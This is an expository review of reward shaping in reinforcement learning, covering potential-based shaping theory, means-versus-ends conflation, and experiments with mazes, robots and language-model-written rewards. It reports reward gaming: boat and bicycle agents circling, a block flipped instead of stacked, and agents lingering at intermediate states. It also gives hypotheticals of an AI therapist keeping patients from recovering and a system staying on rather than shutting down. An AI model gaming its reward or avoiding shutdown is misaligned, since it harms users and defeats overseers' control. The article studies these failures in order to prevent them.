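Hounwanou and colleagues' algorithm has a mismatch of this kind. Its potentials depend on the current subgoal, such as reaching a door. When the learner reaches a state that completes a subgoal, the algorithm uses that state's potential under the old subgoal. When the learner leaves the state, the algorithm uses its potential under the new one. If the first potential is 1 and the second is 0, the learner keeps a bonus of γ. The theorem then no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same, though rewarding a finished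 subgoal may still be sensible.

### A published guarantee that failed

Saying which actions are good is often easier than assigning a potential to every state. A 2015 method called *dynamic potential-based advice* was meant to turn any such advice into potentials without changing the best policy, but Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that it can change the best policy.

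The designer supplies an advice reward, such as 1 for moving right or down in a grid. The method starts with a potential of zero for every state and action pair, then adjusts the potentials until the shaping reward for each move matches the advice. Once the potentials settle, the learner in effect receives the raw advice as a reward. This is a reason for suspicion, because raw advice can change the best policy and potentials were meant to prevent that.

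The error arose because these potentials depend on the action as well as the state. They lower some Q-values in a state more than others, so the learner must add the potentials back before comparing actions. The original argument was that the learner could skip this step because it only needed to add back the initial potentials, which were zero. Behboudian and colleagues proved that it must add back the current potentials, which are no longer zero because they change during training.

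They confirmed this in a grid of four squares, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. Learners using the corrected version settled on the best policy, while those using the original method never did, even with extra exploration. The earlier tests missed the flaw because they did not include bad advice.

When Behboudian and colleagues gave good advice, learners using the correction learned more slowly than learners with no advice. Positive advice drives the potentials below zero, and they keep falling during training. By the time a learner adds back the potential of an advised action, that potential is lower than the one used in the earlier shaping rewards, so the correction discourages the advised action.

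Behboudian and colleagues propose using the advice to influence the choice of action directly, without changing the reward, and fading that influence to zero during training. In their tests, this sped up learning when the advice was good and still led to the best policy when the advice was bad.

### Shaping as a set of first guesses

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives another explanation of why ordinary potentials are harmless. The proof compares two learners that keep a table of estimated Q-values and correct an estimate after every move. One receives potential-based shaping and starts all its estimates at zero. The other receives only the base reward and starts each action's estimate at the potential of the state.

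Suppose both learners move from A to B in the corridor. The move earns no base reward.

- The shaped learner expected 0. It receives a shaping reward of 0.22 and expects nothing more from B, so its estimate was too low by 0.22.
- The other learner expected 0.5 from A. It now expects 0.8 from B, which is worth 0.72 after discounting, so its estimate was also too low by 0.22.

With a learning rate of 0.5, each raises its estimate by 0.11. Wiewiora proves that their updates stay equal as long as the two learners have the same experiences, so their estimates always differ by exactly the potential of the state, which is the same for every action in that state. Most common rules for choosing an action depend only on the differences between the estimates in a state, so under these rules the two learners also behave identically.

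Potential-based shaping is therefore a set of first guesses about how good each state is. Experience replaces these guesses as training continues, so a bad potential does not change the policy the learner eventually reaches. The result also fits Sutton and Barto's advice to put prior knowledge into the learner's initial estimates. For a learner that uses a table, Wiewiora suggests doing that and leaving the reward unchanged.

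The equivalence is less useful for learners that use neural networks. Making a network's initial estimates match a chosen function is harder than filling in a table, while adding a shaping reward is just as easy. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that shaping and initialization behave identically with networks.

### No promise of faster learning

The theorem concerns the policy that is best once learning is complete and places no limit on how long the learner takes to find it. An ideal potential would make learning easy. Klassen notes that this potential is the optimal value of each state, the return that the best policy would earn from there. In the corridor, it is 0.9 at A and 1 at B. With those potentials, each move toward G earns a total of 0 and stepping back from B earns −0.19, so the learner could recognize a mistake without looking further ahead.

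A designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, so the potentials used in practice are estimates. In one of Ng and colleagues' test tasks, an agent crossed a grid with a reward of −1 per step and moved in the intended direction about 80% of the time. The researchers estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8.

Even ideal potentials may not help much if the learner's initial estimates are unsuitable. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found this in a 25 × 25 grid in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. If all the estimates start at 0, the estimate for a correct action stays at 0, so the learner can't distinguish it from actions it hasn't tried. If they start slightly below 0, the estimate for the first correct action rises above the rest.

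Because potentials act as initial value estimates, a poor one can slow learning severely. Wiewiora points out that in tasks with a goal to reach, initial estimates that are too low can make search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With high initial estimates, search time grows much more slowly, at least in deterministic environments.

The effect also depends on the algorithm. R-max, which builds a model of its environment, assumes that anything it has not tried often enough leads to the best possible outcome. Grześ shows that only the potentials of unfamiliar states affect how it explores, however informative the potentials of familiar states are. But *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites a proof that some forms of shaping speed up learners that build models, so shaping can be useful even though the theorem does not address speed.

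### A base reward has to come first

A designer must state a base reward before using the theorem, because without one there is no best policy to preserve. The shaping has a separate formula, and a reader who knows the potentials can recover the base return from a published shaped return by adding the potential of the starting state.

The designer also has to decide whether each term is a hint or part of the objective. A driving reward could give positions near the lane center a high potential. The car would lose reward when it moved over for a cyclist and regain it on returning, so over the whole drive the shaping would not penalize the maneuver. For the same reason, the shaping would not make the best policy favor staying centered. A designer who wanted the car centered for its own sake would have to put that preference in the base reward.

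These benefits depend on labeling the shaping terms. If the designer merges them into a single reward function without marking them, the best policy stays the same, but a reader of the corridor's reward would see a penalty of 0.8 for entering the goal and could easily misunderstand it. Researchers who try to recover objectives from mixed rewards sometimes use the theorem in reverse, to simplify a reward without changing which policies are best.

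Potential-based shaping also preserves the faults of the base reward. Under the invented driving reward with a collision penalty of 10, crashing halfway earned 10 and staying parked earned 0. Adding potentials would change both returns by the same amount, so crashing would still earn 10 more than staying parked.

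## How mixed shaping changes the objective

Shaping that is not potential-based can lead an agent to pursue a goal its designer never intended. In two well-known cases, agents controlling a bicycle and a speedboat learned to go in circles. Researchers had added the shaping term that caused the bicycle's circling, but the speedboat agent was rewarded with its game's own score. Later work has examined how much a reward can favor the steps toward a goal before an agent stops pursuing the goal itself.

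### The bicycle and the speedboat

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent that had to learn both to balance a bicycle and to ride it to a particular place. An added shaping reward for riding toward the goal led the agent to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 meters. This reward was not potential-based, and Ng and colleagues blamed shaping of that kind for several known failures.

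A penalty for wasted time does not necessarily prevent this. Klassen's slides on the theorem by Ng and colleagues include a row of squares where each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. Every trip back and forth then adds 1, so without discounting the agent can always increase its total reward by making another. The penalty per move would have to be at least 1.5 to remove this gain.

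The speedboat comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people who play the video game CoastRunners try to finish a boat race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used those points as the reward. Its agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled widely there, timing its turns to hit each one as it came back. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way around the track, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

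The target points came with the game, and OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the built-in score would reflect finishing the race. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless calls the points a shaping reward and uses the boat as an example of badly designed shaping. The game's makers may well have placed the targets to draw players around the course, in which case the points do work as hints. But the reward had no term for finishing, so there was no base reward to separate them from. Without the points, the boat would have had little or nothing to learn from, and OpenAI would still have had to specify its objective.

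A reward meant to measure the outcome can fail too. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face. It turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it, which also raised that face.

### Means and ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, studied how much of the kind of error in the bicycle example an agent can tolerate. A person wants a *terminal goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it leads to something else. In one of their examples, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes the taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health.

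Shaping terms usually reward instrumental goals. To measure how much these terms distort a reward, Marklund and colleagues compare each state's base reward r, which is what the state is worth in itself, with its value V*, which also includes the rewards an agent can expect to collect afterward if it acts as well as possible. Their tasks never end, so they judge policies by average reward per step and define value as the amount by which future rewards exceed the best average.

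A *proxy* is the reward that the agent actually trains on. It *conflates* reward and value if

proxy = (1 − β) × r + β × V*

for some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The number β is the *degree of conflation*. At 0 the proxy would be the base reward, and at 1 it pays the agent purely for being in promising states. The definition ignores differences of scale, and any constant added to every state, because neither changes which policy has the higher average.

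### Three states, with numbers

Marklund and colleagues' main example has three states:

| State | Base reward | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise remains | Remains |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Reaches the terminal goal | Remains |
| Terminal goal | M | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

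A salesperson's job is a bit like this, with long stretches without a lead, then a tedious negotiation, then a signed contract.

Let M be 20 and ε be 1/100. An agent that always moves spends 100 steps on average in the common state and one step in each of the others, so a full cycle takes 102 steps. Now suppose the proxy gives M/20, or 1, at the instrumental goal instead of −1 and matches the base reward elsewhere. The averages for always moving are:

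base average = (−1 + 20) / 102 ≈ 0.19

proxy average = (1 + 20) / 102 ≈ 0.21

| Policy | Base average | Proxy average |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 1 |

Under the proxy, staying at the instrumental goal earns nearly five times as much reward as moving on. A salesperson paid this way would keep negotiating and never sign a deal. Staying is the worst available policy under the base reward, and Marklund and colleagues call this severe misalignment.

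A reader who saw only the rewards 0, 1 and 20 could not tell that the designer considers the middle state undesirable, because they look like a goal with a little credit for getting close. If the designer had published the base reward and a separate bonus of 2 for the middle state, a reader could have calculated both columns of the table, although the agent would still have stayed put.

The failure depends on how rarely the agent can reach the terminal goal and on the size of the bonus. With this proxy, staying is the best policy only if ε is below 1/19. At 1/15, a value Marklund and colleagues use to illustrate the same environment, a cycle takes 17 steps and always moving earns 21/17, or about 1.24, per step, so the agent would behave as intended. With ε at 1/100, a bonus of 1 would have raised the middle reward only to 0, and moving on would have remained the best policy.

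### How little conflation is enough

To find β for this proxy, we need the value of each state. We set the value of the common state to 0. From the instrumental goal, the agent collects −1 and then 20 before returning to the common state, which is 18.6 more than it would earn in two steps at the average reward of 0.19. The same calculation gives 19.8 for the terminal goal. With a β of 0.1, the instrumental goal's reward is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6, or about 1, and the terminal goal's is still about 20. The proxy therefore has a degree of conflation of about 10%.

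Marklund and colleagues' first theorem covers any degree of conflation β, however small. If a proxy in this environment conflates reward and value by at least β, every policy that maximizes the proxy earns a base average of −1 when M is large enough and ε is small enough. Their proof uses an M greater than 9/β² and an ε less than β/3. For a β of 10%, that means an M greater than 900, but these limits are cautious, since an M of 20 was enough in the case above.

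Comparing the two proxy averages gives the exact tipping point. With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, the agent no longer moves on once β exceeds about 6%. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, the threshold is about 0.2%. In any one version of the environment, a small enough degree of conflation is harmless. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows M and ε to depend on the degree.

Calling the conflation "slight" may also be a little misleading, because a small β, the weight on value, can have a large effect when values are much larger than rewards. Here the instrumental goal has a value of 18.6 and a reward of −1, so a weight of 6% is enough to make its proxy reward positive.

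### Which environments are vulnerable

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation:

- Some states offer high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states offer high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

The bicycle could move toward its goal repeatedly without ever reaching it. Similarly, the boat could finish the race only once but hit the same targets indefinitely.

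Marklund and colleagues find the same pattern in experiments by Ibarz and others (2018), who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent must use a ladder to get a key and complete the level, which ends the game. The learned reward favored the top rung, and the agent stayed there. In Private Eye, the agent moved back and forth under a window instead of catching the suspect behind it. It sometimes jumped and missed, which Marklund and colleagues attribute to a different fault, a reward for almost catching the suspect.

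One hypothetical example is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients in exposure therapy practice resisting a compulsion, at first perhaps for a minute and later for longer. If the program earns reward for each short success, it may earn the most by keeping patients at one minute, because a cured patient leaves and brings no more reward. The company selling it would presumably notice and fix this, but it might then have to fix the same problem at the next intermediate step. Another hypothetical system is supposed to shut down and earns reward for steps toward doing so. It can collect more reward by staying on and repeating those steps.

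### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem applies only to the three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work, and they say their definition of conflation, which requires a single β to fit every state, is probably too strict for real settings. With three states, two adjustable constants and a β can match a wide range of proxies. In a task with thousands of states, a bonus for one subgoal would almost never fit the formula, even if it caused the same problem.

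In the three-state example, a weaker condition is enough. The agent will stay at the instrumental goal if that state's proxy reward is higher than both the common state's and the average proxy reward from always moving. A designer can run a similar check on a larger task by looking for a state or loop where the agent could remain, then comparing the average reward there with that of the intended policy.

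The theorem also assumes that the agent values distant rewards as much as immediate ones. Suppose the agent in the example starts at the instrumental goal with a discount factor of 0.9. Under the proxy, it earns 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 by staying forever and about 20 by always moving, so it moves on. With a discount factor of 0.99, it earns 100 by staying and about 41 by always moving, so it stays. An agent that discounts heavily can therefore behave well under a faulty proxy, and the fault may appear only when someone raises the discount factor.

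### Adding the change in value instead

The problem comes from rewarding the agent for being in a valuable state. Potential-based shaping instead rewards the change in value from one state to the next, and it causes no problem here even at full strength. The agent receives 18.6 for entering the instrumental goal and 1.2 for moving on to the terminal goal, then loses 19.8 on returning to the common state, so the shaping rewards sum to zero over a cycle. If the agent stays at the instrumental goal, the value doesn't change, and it receives only the base reward of −1.

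| Policy | Base average | Base reward plus value | Base reward plus change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 17.6 | −1 |

Both versions contain the same information about which states are promising. Including instrumental goals in a reward is therefore not always a mistake, and the theorem is not an argument against all shaping.

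### Learning the mixture from human choices

A reward can mix means and ends even if nobody writes a shaping term. Developers often learn a reward from people's choices between pairs of short clips of behavior. The standard method assumes that people favor the clip with the higher *partial return*, the total reward within the clip.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot that should reach some treasure quickly and receives a reward of −1 for each step. One clip shows the robot taking a single step away from the treasure, and another shows it taking two steps toward it. The partial returns, which are the summed rewards in each clip, are −1 and −2. The standard model compares these returns, so it predicts that people will tend to prefer the clip of the robot walking away. That would be an odd way to choose, since most people would surely consider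 where each clip leaves the robot.

Marklund and Van Roy therefore propose that people judge a clip by its *bootstrapped return*:

bootstrapped return = rewards in the clip + value of the final state

Marklund and colleagues' second result covers the case where people choose this way but the learning method assumes partial return. They consider pairs of one-step clips that start in the same state. The starting state's reward is the same for both clips, so the person's choice depends only on the values of the two final states, but the learning method attributes it to those states' rewards. With unlimited data and enough different comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so β is 1.

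In the three-state example, a person watching clips that start at the instrumental goal would choose, about 77% of the time, the one that reaches the terminal goal, because the difference in value is only 1.2. With the common state again set to 0, the method would learn rewards of 0, 18.6 and 19.8 for the three states. Staying at the instrumental goal would then earn 18.6 per step, while always moving would earn 0.38. At this degree of conflation, the failure no longer requires an extreme environment. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with ε at 1/100, it happens for any M above about 1.01.

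They expect longer clips to produce a partial mixture of reward and value and still lead to severe misalignment, but their theorem covers only one-step clips.

### What people's choices reflect

The second result assumes that people add up rewards and a forecast. A rival theory is that people judge *regret*, how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports that regret described real human preferences better than partial return did. This is good evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a clip, but it does not show that they use bootstrapped return.

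*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people choose by regret, as the rival theory holds, the standard method learns an approximation of the *optimal advantage*, which is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. Potential-based shaping produces the same quantity when the potential is the optimal value, so learning it exactly would preserve the best policies.

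When clips start in the same state and actions have deterministic outcomes, the regret and bootstrapped-return theories predict the same choices, because the two quantities differ only in sign and by the value of the starting state. The difference in what the method learns comes partly from where it can assign reward. Marklund and colleagues' learner assigns reward only to states, so it turns a preference for reaching the instrumental goal into a reward for every step spent there. A learner that assigns reward to actions can reward entering that state and penalize staying in it. It would still need comparisons between clips with different starting states, since otherwise it could add any amount to the rewards of all the actions in one state.

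Learned advantages also contain errors. If they are used as rewards, and the best actions around a loop have learned advantages slightly above 0, an agent can keep gaining reward by going around the loop forever. Knox and colleagues found that the effect of such errors depends on the highest total reward available from any loop. They conclude that choosing the action with the highest learned advantage in each state is simpler and better than training an agent with the advantages as rewards.

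Marklund and Van Roy suggest learning two functions from the choices, one for reward and one for the person's forecasts. They prove that, under their assumptions, the learned reward will match the person's goals even if the forecasts are wrong. They tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One mistakenly believed the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The method recovered the same reward from both but needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

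Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because the forecasts then canceled out and only the rewards within the clips could affect the choice. The simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes, so the experiment tests the learning method but not whether real people choose this way.

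## Experiments on keeping shaping separate

Designers have several ways to guide a learner while keeping the base reward separate from shaping. They can use only potential-based shaping, let a program adjust the weight of the shaping reward, remove shaping partway through training, or write the objective in a form that needs less shaping. Researchers have tested most of these methods, but only on a few tasks each, and one exists only as a written procedure.

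| Method | Tests | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Grid mazes, simulated robot arms | Task success, base return |
| Learning how much weight to give a hint | A grid and three simulated control tasks | Base return |
| Dropping the shaping after a first stage | Simulated and real four-legged robot | Speed in the commanded direction |
| Having a language model write and revise the shaping | Grid mazes, simulated robots | Task success, or return where success is undefined |
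| Constraints in place of weighted terms | Simulated and real six-legged robot | Final posture |
| Fitting weights to choices between outcomes | None | None |

### Potentials in a maze

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured how potential-based shaping affects learning. Their agent crosses a 9 × 9 grid to reach a goal in the opposite corner. A line of wall or lava with a single gap blocks the way, and the layout changes every episode. The agent sees only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 patch of the grid and has no memory. It earns a reward between 0.1 and 1 for reaching the goal, depending on its speed, and nothing if it steps into lava or runs out of time after 324 steps.

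The researchers tried two potentials, one based on straight-line distance to the goal and one on the shortest walkable path. Both start at −1 and rise toward 0 as the agent approaches the goal. For comparison, they tried a plain bonus for each step that reduced the straight-line distance, with no deduction for moving away. They trained PPO ten times under each condition and chose their main comparisons and statistical tests in advance. The scores below are success rates averaged over all of training, so they reflect both how quickly the agent learned and how often it succeeded by the end. They exclude shaping rewards.

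| Training reward | Wall, wide view | Wall, narrow view | Lava, wide view | Lava, narrow view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward only | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Plain bonus for getting closer | 0.00 | Not tested | 0.00 | Not tested |

The shortest-path potential helped in the lava task, where unshaped agents usually failed because they never found the gap. The straight-line potential often pointed toward the lava instead of the gap and gave no clear benefit. In the wall task, unshaped agents already did well. With the narrow view, the straight-line potential slowed their learning, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). A correctly applied potential can therefore make training worse.

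The good results with the shortest path also depended on computing the potential from a complete map, which designers may not have and the agent never sees. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not test other ways of giving the agent the same information, so some of the benefit may come from the map rather than from shaping.

None of the 20 runs with the plain bonus learned the task. Moving back and forth between two squares earns a discounted total of about 2.0, while reaching the goal earns at most 1. This bonus used the same distances as the straight-line potential, so the runs failed because it had no deduction for moving away.

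### Early deaths, discounting and constants

Potential-based shaping also made agents die more often early in training. The potentials are negative everywhere except in states that end the episode, where they must be 0, so stepping into lava raises the potential to 0. Halfway to the goal, an agent using the straight-line potential receives about 0.5 for stepping into lava but only 0.12 for the best step forward. Over a whole episode the shaping adds up to the same amount either way, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent early in training has not learned this yet. With the wide view, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava, compared with 29% with the shortest-path potential and 23% without shaping. Such deaths do no damage in a simulation, but they could destroy a real robot.

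Discounting has a less obvious effect. The shaping reward has two parts:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The first part rewards progress. The second depends only on where the agent ends up. When potentials are negative, it gives the agent a small bonus on every step, even if the agent only turns on the spot. With γ at 0.99, an agent that stays as far from the goal as it started collects 0.01 per step from the second part, or 3.24 over 324 steps. An agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps collects only about 0.1 from it.

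These bonuses don't change the best policy, because they cancel in the discounted return of a whole episode. But PPO learns from shorter stretches, and the software rescales the rewards. In the narrow-view wall task, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned the task. In those runs, episodes that timed out collected more undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14).

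To test whether the per-step bonus caused the failures, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to every potential except those of states that end an episode. This constant turns the bonus into a small penalty and leaves the ranking of policies almost unchanged. Two of ten runs still never learned, and the average score was 0.61, close to the 0.65 without the constant. The per-step bonus alone therefore does not explain the failures. The constant also had the drawback of reducing the reward for the final step into the goal by 1. The researchers designed this test after seeing the first results, and the cause of the failures remains unknown.

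Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, prove that for simple policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from observed returns, potential-based shaping leaves the average update unchanged and can make updates noisier. From any state s, the shaping rewards still to come add up to −Φ(s) whatever the agent does next, so on average they favor no action. PPO also uses a learned estimate of future reward. If that estimate accounted perfectly for the potentials, they would again make no difference, so their effect on PPO, good or bad, comes from imperfect estimates and other approximations in training.

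### Potentials from a vision-language model

Potential-based shaping still requires someone to write the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) automates this step using a model that interprets images and text. Given two images of a robot at work and a short description of the goal, the model chooses which image is closer to success. A smaller network learns to give each image a score that predicts these choices, and the program converts the scores to potentials between 0 and 0.9. The base reward for reaching the goal is 1, so the limit of 0.9 keeps the shaped reward there positive.

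Müller and Kudenko tested the method on seven simulated robot-arm tasks, such as pressing a button and opening a microwave. They judged every policy by its discounted base return, with five training runs per method. Adding the potentials gave better results than using the base reward alone in all seven tasks, although only slightly better for opening a drawer and a door.

They also tested an earlier method that adds similar learned scores directly to the reward. It did about as well as the potentials on the window and microwave tasks but interfered with learning on the button, burner and light-switch tasks. A hand-written dense reward did better than the potentials on the drawer and door tasks, which is unsurprising because it used exact positions that the learned potential had to infer from images. The hand-written reward did worse on the button task, apparently because it favored a policy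 that was not the best under the base reward.

The image model was not very accurate. It chose correctly between 48% and 75% of the time, depending on the task, and always choosing the same side would have scored 49.5%. On four of the tasks it chose the second image at least 80% of the time, even though the researchers showed it every pair in both orders.

To test the effect of errors, they replaced the model with correct answers and flipped a chosen share of them. The agent learned to open the door clearly faster once 60% of the answers were correct. When every answer was wrong, it learned more slowly at first but still learned the task, as expected from the theorem. These runs eventually overtook the unshaped ones, perhaps because any strong shaping signal made the arm explore more.

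### Learning how far to trust a hint

Some hints, such as "push left now", concern actions rather than states, so they do not fit an ordinary potential. Gupta and colleagues developed a method, BARFI, that accepts such hints and learns how much weight to give them. The designer provides a base reward and a hint reward, and the program trains the agent on a combination:

training reward = learned term + a × base reward + b × hint reward

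The weights a and b can differ from state to state. At the lower level, the program trains a policy on this combination. At the upper level, it measures the policy's base return and adjusts the learned term and the weights to raise that return. If a hint misleads the agent, its weight can fall to zero or become negative. The upper level also favors a lower discount factor, which encourages training rewards that give useful feedback immediately.

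The researchers compared this method with adding the hint at full strength and with using it as a potential. The scores below are for balancing a pole (maximum 500) and for driving an underpowered car up a hill.

| Use of the hint | Pole, good hint | Pole, bad hint | Car, good hint | Car, partly useful hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level method | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Simple addition | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
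| Potential | 9 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Simple addition worked slightly better than the two-level method when the pole hint was good, but failed when the hint was bad. The two-level method did well in every case, which matters because designers often can't tell in advance whether a hint is good.

The very poor results for potentials are not a fair test of ordinary potential-based shaping, because these potentials depended on the action. After the agent chooses an action, the remaining shaping rewards add up to minus that action's potential, so taking a recommended action lowers the agent's return. This also explains why the bad hint produced a perfect score. Behboudian and colleagues showed that a learner with such potentials must add them back before comparing actions.

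In another test, an agent earned 100 for reaching the goal and a shaping reward of 50 for entering the center of a grid. The two-level method learned to penalize entering the center, which removed the incentive to circle around it. The researchers also trained a simulated running robot with a reward for moving forward and a penalty for torque. When they quadrupled the penalty, only the two-level methods kept improving.

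That last result is good only if the torque penalty was a hint rather than part of the real objective. The combined training reward can also be hard to interpret, but readers can consult the base reward, which the upper level optimizes.

This was an early step toward automatic control of shaping. At about the same time, other researchers published a similar two-level approach and analyzed how fast it converges. Later attempts to automate shaping have had mixed results. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite work by Adamczyk and others (2025) in which agents used their own estimates of future reward as potentials. This improved learning in some environments and made it worse in others.

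### Removing the shaping before training ends

In *SHOES*, Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) train a four-legged robot to walk in shoes and remove all the shaping partway through training. In the first stage, a simulated barefoot robot learns from 15 reward terms. Two reward it for following the commanded velocity and turning rate, and the other 13 cover matters such as posture, gait, foot clearance and falls.

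The researchers then put shoes on the robot and set all 13 of those weights to zero. They also freeze the original network, which has about 190,000 parameters, and train a small add-on with about 5,600. The robot can keep the gait it learned from the shaping while the add-on learns only to follow commands.

The score was speed in the commanded direction, as a percentage of the barefoot robot's speed. In simulation, flat shoes reduced the score to 67%, and 30,000 steps of second-stage training raised it to 93.5%, averaged over six runs. On a real robot told to walk backward at 0.30 meters per second, the speed rose from 0.10 to 0.25 meters per second.

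The simulated robot also fell less often, even though the second-stage reward had no penalty for falling. Across four kinds of more difficult footwear, including skates, the share of runs with falls dropped from 55% to 6%. Its commands to the joints became slightly more abrupt. Three of those four kinds scored above 100%, which means only that the robot moved faster than it had barefoot, not that it better followed the commands it was given.

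Tsuruhara and colleagues say that keeping the shaping terms in the second stage made the robot stand still or walk timidly. They give no figures for this, and they also changed the tracking reward. If the robot stands still when commanded to move at 0.3 meters per second, the first-stage velocity term gives it exp(−0.3² / 0.25), or about 0.70 out of a possible 1. The second-stage term falls much faster as the error grows, and would give it almost nothing out of a possible 10. This stricter term may be much of the reason the robot kept moving. Results from a run with the new tracking terms and the old shaping would help to separate the two effects.

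### Shaping written by language models

When a language model writes the shaping, it usually provides no guarantee that the best policy will stay the same. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* tests such rewards in 13 environments and, where possible, measures success separately from the reward. A model first wrote a shaping function from a description of the task. In the revised version, it could rewrite the function up to three times after seeing the results of short training runs. These are the average success rates for four of the grid tasks, with ten runs per condition:

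| Task | No shaping | Hand-written | Model, first attempt | Model, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key and open a door | 2% | 100% | 58% | 98% |
| Find a key in a corridor of rooms | 12% | 29% | 31% | 87% |
| Cross a gap in lava | 64% | 63% | 38% | 54% |
| Find a goal among four rooms | 27% | 18% | 20% | 23% |

Shaping greatly improved results on the first task, where unshaped agents given 50% more episodes still succeeded only 5% of the time. In the lava and four-room tasks, however, the average was highest without shaping.

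The model's first attempts failed in two main ways. Some gave so much reward for small steps that it outweighed the reward for finishing. One function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward in the key-and-door task, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. Others described the environment incorrectly, for example by using the wrong number for an action. When the researchers supplied a complete description of the interface, automatic checks no longer found errors of the second kind.

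The revision process warns of possible reward hacking if the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%. It can compare the two only because the researchers kept success separate from the reward. Two running tasks had no definition of success, so the software always recorded a success rate of zero and warned of reward hacking after every trial. The model responded by removing terms that had been helping. The warning did not always help on the grid tasks either. In a small test with three runs, turning it off raised success in the corridor task from 71% to 100%.

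The gains in the table also overstate the value of revision, because the models had better instructions for their revisions than for their first attempts. In a stricter comparison, three language models received the same detailed advice for both. Revisions scored higher on average in five of six cases, but none of the differences was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Much of the improvement may come from telling the model about common mistakes before it starts.

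### A dense reward with no visible cost

Some dense rewards work well without any formal guarantee. Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to turn a crystal until a chosen axis lines up with an X-ray beam. At step t, the agent receives:

reward = 100 × (reduction in angle to the target) / (starting angle × √t)

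The agent receives another 100 for getting within 5 degrees of the target in at most 50 steps. The researchers compared this dense reward with a sparse reward of −1 per step and 100 for success. On cubic crystals, with five training runs each, the agent learned faster from the dense reward but performed equally well with either by the end.

The formula helps explain why the dense reward caused no obvious harm. Suppose the crystal starts 20 degrees from the target and the agent turns it 10 degrees at a time. Turning it straight to the target earns 50 on the first step, 35 on the second and 100 for finishing, or 185 in all. Turning it back and forth between 20 and 10 degrees earns 50, loses 35, earns 29, loses 25 and so on, so the total never exceeds 50.

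Oppliger and colleagues therefore avoided the bicycle agent's problem without using exact potentials. They could also check the result against the sparse reward, which supports their claim about final performance better than a rising dense-reward curve would.

### Constraints in place of weights

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, remove the reward function altogether and describe a task by the limits that the robot must respect. Their robot has six telescopic legs and must stand up from a random pose. The designers require it to:

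- finish with each hip within 0.001 radians and each knee within 1 millimeter of its target
- avoid falling
- keep its body off the floor
- swing its legs at no more than 2 radians per second
- finish level

The training program gives each limit a weight, known as a *Lagrange multiplier*. The weight starts at zero, rises while the robot is breaking the limit and falls once the robot stays within it by a margin. For example, the weight on staying level rose until about the middle of training, then fell after the robot had learned to finish level. The designer does not have to find these weights by trial and error. Readers can also see what behavior the designer will accept, because a maximum of 2 radians per second is much easier to interpret than a weight of −10.

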